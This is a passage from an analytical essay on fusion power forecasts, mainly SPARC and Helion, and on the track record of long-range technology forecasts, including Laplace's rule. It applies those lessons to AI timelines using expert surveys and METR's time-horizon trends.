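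If SPARC passes Q = 1 in 2027, it will be two years late on a forecast made four years ahead. That would be good for a large project. But much of the remaining work will be commissioning, when engineers first run all the systems together and tend to find faults. First plasma is also a modest milestone, which Shankland compares to riding with training wheels. Operators will raise the power gradually afterwards.

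SPARC's designers aim for a Q of more than 10, so the machine could fall well short of their target and still pass 1. By the rough formula that links Q to the triple product, TFTR's plasma reached about a third of the triple product it needed for break-even. If SPARC's plasma fell short of the triple product needed for a Q of 10 by the same factor, its Q would still be about 1.3. Phil Snyder, who leads the company's plasma physics, says that Q above 1 is "not an extremely difficult milestone" for such a machine.

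This is a much stronger argument than any Helion has made publicly, because it is based on decades of measurements from other tokamaks. It still depends on SPARC running at nearly full field and current without damaging itself. NIF's scientists were also confident in 2009, but they were badly wrong.

CFS also publishes more. In June 2026 it announced five peer-reviewed papers in the *Journal of Plasma Physics* on the physics of ARC, its planned power plant (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). The company says in its headline that the papers validate the physics. Peer reviewers can check calculations, but only a working machine can show whether a plasma behaves as predicted. The papers will be most useful once SPARC runs, because outside physicists can then compare the machine's results with predictions made in advance.

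The company wants to build the first ARC in Chesterfield County, Virginia, and to supply about 400 megawatts to the grid in the early 2030s. That leaves perhaps five years after SPARC passes Q = 1, whereas fission took eleven and a half years from Fermi's pile to the grid at Obninsk. SPARC will not generate electricity or breed tritium, so ARC will have to do both for the first time. Carter says that the industry has yet to seriously address breeding and several other problems, and hopes the national laboratories will take them on. The forecast of ARC power in the early 2030s is therefore much less reliable than the forecast that SPARC will pass Q = 1 in 2027.

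### Who gives the dates

The Fusion Industry Association, the companies' trade body, asks them every year when fusion will first supply a grid, and most choose a date in the 2030s. The respondents run companies that need investment, and they know that investors will read the results. Companies that have closed no longer answer, so the survey loses some of the forecasters who turned out to be wrong.

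People outside the companies tend to give later dates. Carter led a 2021 report for the US Department of Energy that set 2040 as the target for a pilot plant. He now thinks one is feasible in the 2030s because of private investment, though he says no company can do it alone. John Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. They could both be right, because Holdren is talking about something customers would choose to buy, not a pilot plant.

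China's dates fall between those of the companies and Western governments. The builders of BEST, a state-backed tokamak in Hefei, plan to finish it in 2027 and to generate some electricity from fusion by about 2030. As with Polaris, it could do this without producing more electricity than it uses.

Fundraising can make the best-known dates too early even if every company is honest. Suppose the first plant will really open in 2040, and ten companies each estimate the date in good faith, with a typical error of five years either way. On average, the earliest of the ten estimates will be about 2032. If investors back the company with the earliest date, the public will mostly hear a forecast that is about eight years too early.

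Helion fits this account well. Neuhauser attributes its $15.5 billion valuation to the promise of commercial fusion years before its competitors. The company kept raising money after that promise changed. Stiffler (2026) reports in *Helion funding round grows to $500M* that it added $35 million to its latest round a week after Neuhauser's report. But CFS has raised more than twice as much as Helion with a later date for its plant, so investors also care about other things.

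### Are missed targets normal for a start-up?

Supporters reply that start-ups usually miss their dates and that a delay matters little if the product eventually works. An ambitious date can make a team work faster, and private investors bear most of the cost of failure. Kirtley says the surest path to commercial fusion is "building, learning and iterating as quickly as possible". On this view, critics should judge Helion by its seven machines rather than its press releases.

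This is a reasonable defence of the companies as businesses, but not of their dates. If ambitious targets are normal, a utility planning for 2035 should add several years to any date a company announces. How many depends on the company's record. CFS's date for Q above 1 has slipped two years since 2021, so a reader might add two or three more. Helion's date for net energy slipped seven years over a seven-year period, and the company no longer gives one, so a reader can't use its record to choose a sensible number of years to add.

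### Results to expect by about 2030

Several results due in the next few years could settle parts of the argument about why fusion has been late.

| Result | Due | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC passes Q = 1 | 2027 | Strong magnets and a single owner can succeed where TFTR and JET fell short | The reason matters: poor confinement would point to the physics, and late construction to the difficulty of large projects |
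| SPARC approaches Q = 10 | After Q = 1 | The formulas behind ITER and ARC hold in a plasma that largely heats itself | ARC probably needs a new design |
| Polaris returns more electricity than a pulse uses | No date | Nicolas was too pessimistic, and net electricity does not require ignition | Orion has little chance of working as planned |
| Orion supplies more electricity than it draws for thirty days | 2028 to 2030 | A company will have beaten the official dates by about ten years | Helion will have missed another date, even if it has begun "initial operations" |

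SPARC's result will be the most informative, because CFS has published what it expects and has enough money to finish the machine. If SPARC is built promptly and reaches a Q of 5 or more, the view that fusion lost decades to large, slow machines will look much stronger. If it runs at full power and its Q stays below 1, more money and better management will seem less likely to help. Either result will provide little evidence about whether anyone wants to buy a second plant, which Lidsky doubted in 1983. That depends on how much ARC costs and how often it breaks down.

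## What fission and fusion say about forecasting other technologies, including AI

People often cite fission and fusion in arguments about new technologies, and now about when AI will match human abilities, but they draw opposite lessons from them. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine nine years before Enrico Fermi's reactor ran in Chicago, which shows that experts can call something impossible shortly before it is done. The lesson from fusion is that experts can also be too optimistic for a long time, since they have been predicting dates for fusion power for seventy years and it still hasn't arrived.

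The lessons conflict less than they seem to, because Rutherford was wrong about feasibility and the fusion forecasters were wrong about timing. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on its author's reading of old predictions, argues that educated opinion usually underestimates what will become feasible, while habitual forecasters judge feasibility better but are often too optimistic about dates.

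One reason for the first mistake is that a technology can take many forms. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) points out that proving one design will fail isn't enough, because another that nobody has imagined may succeed. Rutherford was right to rule out particle beams, but they were only one design. The paper also warns that expecting more progress doesn't by itself produce accurate dates. Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer known for describing experts' failures of imagination, was very optimistic about technology but still put superhuman AI as late as 2080.

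### Why two famous cases can't give a rate

Measuring how often experts wrongly dismiss ideas requires counting all their dismissals, including the correct ones. If experts dismiss a thousand ideas and five of them work, the experts are wrong half a per cent of the time, but popular histories will be about the five. Few people remember the Berlin physicist who hoped to split atoms with lightning, or anyone who correctly told him that it wouldn't lead to a power station.

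Fusion, by contrast, is famous because it has been funded for so long without being finished that its delays have become a joke. People rarely joke about technologies that arrive on time, and they stop talking about ones that their backers abandon.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most arguments on the subject consist of hand-picked examples, with optimists listing old predictions that look prescient and pessimists listing embarrassing ones. Choosing the forecasters first helps only a little, because two reasonable ways of choosing them led to opposite impressions. *The track record of futurists seems fine* examined Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, chosen because they had thought hard about the future rather than because they had been right. *Futurist predictions* started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found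 some very low hit rates.

### How often technology forecasts come true

A better method is to take every checkable forecast from a set of documents. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes an early attempt by George Wise, who sorted forecasts into 18 fields in 1976. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had a panel judge a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared forecasting methods in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), and Mullins followed up in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) with forecasts made at least ten years ahead. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army technologists to judge what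 writers in the 1990s had expected of ground warfare in 2020. Kott and Perconti also summarise a small study of mental health care by Parente and Anderson-Parente.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise, 1976 | A large number, in 18 fields | Judged correct | 18% (housing) to 78% (best field) |
| Albright, 2002 | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Good and timely | Under 50%; about 80% for computers and communication |
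| Parente and Anderson-Parente, 2011 | 18, made in 1981 for 2011 | Happened or not, as predicted | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | About 300 | Happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead; 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti, 2018 | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system existed by 2020 | 76% |
| Mullins, 2018 (technology only) | 128, ten years or more ahead | Happened close to the predicted year | 37% |

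The rates run from 14 to 76 per cent largely because the researchers asked different questions. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if a tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if it had existed since 2005. Fye's and Mullins's teams allowed an error of only 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The army study therefore mostly measures whether the predicted event happened, while the other two measure how accurately forecasters predicted when. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

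The high score in the army study has other causes too. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, gave partial credit, and drew one of their five sources from a military adventure novel. More seriously, they admit that they didn't count technologies nobody had predicted. A list of forecasts made in 1937 for 1942 would have contained no fission reactor, and the omission wouldn't have lowered its score. Hit rates of this kind therefore can't show how often a technology arrives unpredicted, as fission did.

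Studies disagree on whether forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look. Fye's team found that accuracy dropped steeply after ten years. Mullins, using the same rule, found that 34 per cent of forecasts were right at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that. Her forecasts covered economics and population as well as technology, and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the work, had picked the documents partly for their rigour, so they may have been better forecasts. She estimated that random guessing would have scored 21 per cent, though Open Philanthropy doesn't find that benchmark convincing. Forecasts that extrapolated measured trends scored 48 per cent and expert forecasts only 16 per cent, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one study.

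The studies agree more about which subjects are easier to forecast. In the army study, forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. By this standard, fusion is one of the harder subjects to forecast.

Forecasters were also far too confident. Open Philanthropy concluded from the wording of Kahn and Wiener's list that they probably expected 90 to 95 per cent of the hundred innovations to appear by 2000, but fewer than half did.

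These rates suggest that chance could explain fusion's record. Six forecasts made between 1955 and 1975 gave dates for fusion that proved wrong. If each had independently had a 37 per cent chance of being right, all six would have failed about 6 per cent of the time. Among a hundred technologies with six such forecasts each, about six would have a record that bad by chance, and those are the ones people would joke about.

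### Do forecasts err early or late?

Fye's team and Mullins both found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, although fusion's history would suggest that long-range forecasts are usually too early. But an error in years can be calculated only for an event that has happened, and Mullins could calculate one for 236 of the 423 forecasts in her main analysis. A prediction of fusion power by 2000 would count as a failure but would not affect the average error, because nobody yet knows how many years too early it was.

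She had also removed twelve forecasts as outliers, apparently all for events that came more than 23 years late. Without them, events arrived on average about a year sooner than forecast, but including them would make the average event later than forecast. The finding of no bias is therefore weak, and forecasts of difficult technologies could easily tend to be too early without the results showing it.

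Almost all of Mullins's expert forecasts came from a panel that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, questioned in 1964. The panel was too cautious on some questions, as Rutherford was, and too hopeful on others, as Homi Bhabha was. Of 58 forecasts, 19 had come true by the time she checked, on average six years sooner than the experts expected, and the other 39 hadn't happened. Bauman adds in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the panel expected the world population to reach eight billion in 2100, about 80 years too late, and that one member predicted armies would control gravity.

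### Laplace's rule

A forecaster who knows nothing about a technology except how long people have failed to build it can still calculate a probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, worked out the method in the eighteenth century. It treats each year as a new attempt with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumes at the start that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1 ÷ (n + 1). For n + m failures it is 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years also fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives:

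chance of success within m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Fusion programmes are about 75 years old, so the chance of a first power plant within ten years is 10 ÷ 86, or about 12 per cent. That estimate seems sensible, but it depends on which year the count begins.

| Event | Counting from | Years of failure | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission reactor within four years, as of the end of 1938 | 1903, when physicists measured the heat of radium | 35 | 10% |
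| The same | 1933, when Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction | 5 | 40% |
| The same | December 1938, when Hahn and Strassmann found fission | 0 | 80% |
| Fusion plant within ten years, as of 2026 | 1951, when the early programmes were starting | 75 | 12% |
| The same | December 2022, when a laser passed Q = 1 | 4 | 67% |
| Human-level AI within ten years, as of 2026 | 1956, when the field held its founding workshop | 70 | 12% |
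| The same | 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 | 40% |

Each starting point has some merit. Nobody could have built a fission reactor before knowing about fission, so the years before 1938 hardly count as attempts. But a forecaster who restarts the count after every breakthrough will always expect success soon. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. Starting the count from that announcement would have implied an 80 per cent chance of a working cold fusion reactor within four years, but other laboratories couldn't reproduce the effect.

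The 80 per cent comes from an assumption hidden in the rule. With no failures yet, Laplace's formula gives any new idea an even chance of succeeding in its first year. In its work on AI timelines, Open Philanthropy calls this "implausibly high" and lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance. If that chance is 1 in k, a simple version of the revised formula is:

chance of success within m years = m ÷ (n + m + k − 1)

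With k = 100, fission's chance just before 1939 is 3 per cent counting from 1903 and 4 per cent counting from its discovery, so the starting year barely matters. Fusion's chance for the next ten years falls from 12 to 5 per cent. But the choice of k is also arbitrary, since the calculation gives no reason to prefer 10 or 1,000.

The result also depends on how long an attempt is assumed to last. If an attempt lasts a month rather than a year, Laplace's original rule gives fission 98 per cent instead of 80, while fusion stays at 12. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to the revised method, uses calendar years. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that a "first trial" at building AI has no clear meaning, and called the approach "useless". The objection is hard to answer for a new field, but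 it is too harsh for an old one, where small changes in the inputs have little effect on the answer.

After n years of failure, the original rule gives an even chance of success within the next n + 1 years. A technology that people have pursued for ten years is therefore about ten years away, and one they have pursued for twenty is about twenty years away. Each further year of failure moves the expected date two years later. This is almost exactly the harsher version of the fusion joke that Turchi remembered hearing.

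### When evidence should override the rule

Laplace's rule uses only elapsed time, so a forecaster with better evidence should abandon it. In July 1942, someone applying the rule and counting from 1903 would have put the chance of a reactor within a year at 1 in 41. But Fermi's team had just measured k, the multiplication factor, at 1.007, and their reactor ran five months later.

Fusion's forecasters also had a measurement, but it was less useful. In 1978 the trend in the triple product pointed to break-even by 1983. Laplace's rule, counting from 1951, gave a better forecast, a 15 per cent chance of break-even by then.

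Both measurements had a known target, so a known target isn't enough to make a forecast reliable. Fermi could calculate how a large pile would behave from a small one, and his remaining work was more of what his team had already done. The tokamak builders had no theory that let them do this, and nobody had paid for all the machines that their trend required. The more the remaining steps resemble the completed ones, the more weight a forecaster should give the trend over the base rate.

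### Szilard and Fermi in the argument about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has long used Fermi as a warning. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* points out that Fermi was 90 per cent sure a uranium chain reaction was impossible three years before he produced one. He returned to the story in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares.

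The If Anyone Builds It page *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells the story of Fermi's "Nuts!" and his ten per cent estimate. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who had pressed him for the number, replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The page concludes that one person can sometimes see that a drastic technology is possible before anyone else does, and that even a great expert's first reaction to it is a poor guide. It expressly rejects the idea that every remote danger deserves attention.

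The page goes straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to his talk with Fermi, as if they happened close together, and describes Fermi as willing to publish in front of Germany's "new chancellor". The talk took place in early 1939, when Hitler had been in power for six years and fission had been discovered only a month before. By then Szilard had an element that might work, which he had lacked in 1933. Fermi gave a low estimate without data, helped to collect the data, and changed his mind within about two months.

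That makes Fermi a weaker example of expert blindness than the story suggests, because events that a forecaster gives a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. *If Anyone Builds It* anticipates part of this defence. It mentions readers who suppose that Fermi had reasons, such as that a planet full of uranium had never blown up, and replies that people can always find equally plausible arguments against something true. But people can also find such arguments for something false, as Szilard did for beryllium.

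None of these objections undermines Rabi's remark, because it concerns how to respond to a ten per cent chance, not whether that estimate was right. Used that way, the story supports precautions against AI but does not help predict when AI will become dangerous.

The 1939 disagreement also ended quickly, unlike today's argument about the danger from AI. A neutron count ended it in two months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes four months of discussion between specialists, who were more worried about AI, and generalists with good forecasting records. Participants were rewarded for sharing their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Nobody has found a measurement for the danger from AI equivalent to the neutron count.

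### "Always twenty years away"

People who doubt predictions about AI prefer the comparison with fusion, and say that human-level AI has always been twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this claim in *How We're Predicting AI*, using 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the middle of any range. Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The paper found little support for a rival theory, that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

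The paper's best-known conclusion was that experts and non-experts were indistinguishable. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet, and both men agreed with her. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then divided the predictions again:

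| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

As in fusion, the people trying to build human-level AI were the most optimistic. But only about a third of all the predictions were for 10 to 25 years away, so "always twenty years away" describes many of them but not most.

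A forecast can keep giving the same wait without being mistaken. A radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years has an even chance of decaying in the next twenty years, however long it has already lasted. If AI depended on a discovery that was equally likely to come in any year, an honest forecaster would give the same wait every time. Armstrong and Sotala drew a related distinction between "grind", which takes known amounts of work, and "insight", which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. They thought its age suggested that a solution wasn't close, which is also how Laplace's rule works. In 2012, after 153 years without a proof, the rule would have given an even chance of one within another 154 years.

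Predicted dates for AI have moved closer since 2012, whereas fusion's moved about 28 years later between 1993 and 2023. Grace and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers on when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it was 2047. The date had barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one. This shift doesn't make the new date right, and fusion experts also grew more confident after the Soviet tokamak results of 1968.

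Expertise may help with some long-range questions and not others. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Forecasters can draw on a long history of similar cases for that question, but not for human-level AI.

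### Comparing AI with each case

| Feature | Fission, 1939–42 | Fusion since 1951 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable progress | k, with a target of 1 | Triple product, with a target that depends on temperature | Several measures, with no agreed target |
| Useful products on the way | None | Very few | Many |
| Investment | Tiny, then enormous | Moderate and unsteady | Enormous |
| Cheap small experiments | Yes, and they predicted the full-size pile | Yes, but large plasmas behave differently | Yes, with partial success |
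| Agreed end point | Yes | Yes, if the forecaster names one | No |

AI resembles fission in how fast its measurements are changing. The evaluator METR tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks that mostly involve software, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, they would reach a working month (about 167 hours) by September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) by autumn 2028.

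A sceptic can answer that fusion's triple product was also growing fast in 1978, and that extending the line gave the wrong date. The supporter's best reply is that AI developers have kept building larger systems, whereas tokamak records stopped when governments stopped finishing larger tokamaks. The forecast then depends on the spending continuing. The reply also doesn't address the sceptic's other point, that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, amounts to human-level AI, whereas Fermi knew that a chain reaction would start at k = 1. A model could finish a year's programming and still fail at work that is hard to check.

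AI and fusion differ most clearly in products and investment. Congress lost interest in fusion when oil became cheap, and the programme had nothing to sell. Anthropic, a leading AI company, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. That is more than twenty times the whole federal fusion budget for 2025. Customers who pay for today's models help to fund the next ones, so AI depends less on the support of one legislature. Sceptics can reply that Anthropic still made an operating loss that quarter, and that selling useful software doesn't show that human-level AI is near. The history of fission supports the second point, since utilities bought hundreds of reactors but the breeder reactors that were supposed to follow never became a large industry.

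AI falls between fission and fusion in how well small experiments predict the behavior of large systems. Developers train small models and use formulas called scaling laws to predict how well a much larger one will predict text. This is closer to Fermi's graphite columns than to anything in fusion, and it lets researchers learn in weeks. But scaling laws come from curve-fitting, like the formula behind ITER, and researchers can't determine which jobs a model will be able to do from a good prediction of its average error. Fermi's columns had a similar limit, since researchers couldn't have predicted the xenon problem at Hanford from them.

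Neither fission nor fusion helps much in defining the end point for AI. Everyone in Chicago could agree that the pile had started, and engineers can agree on whether a fusion plant has supplied more electricity than it used. AI's end point is much less clear. In Grace's 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 as the date when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 as the date when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, yet rewording the question moved the date by 69 years, more than twice as far as fusion's dates slipped in three decades.

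A forecaster can avoid this by making a narrower prediction, such as a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 a public model will complete half the tasks in a named test that take a skilled person a month. Somebody would also have to build the test before then, because METR has had difficulty finding tasks hard enough for current models.
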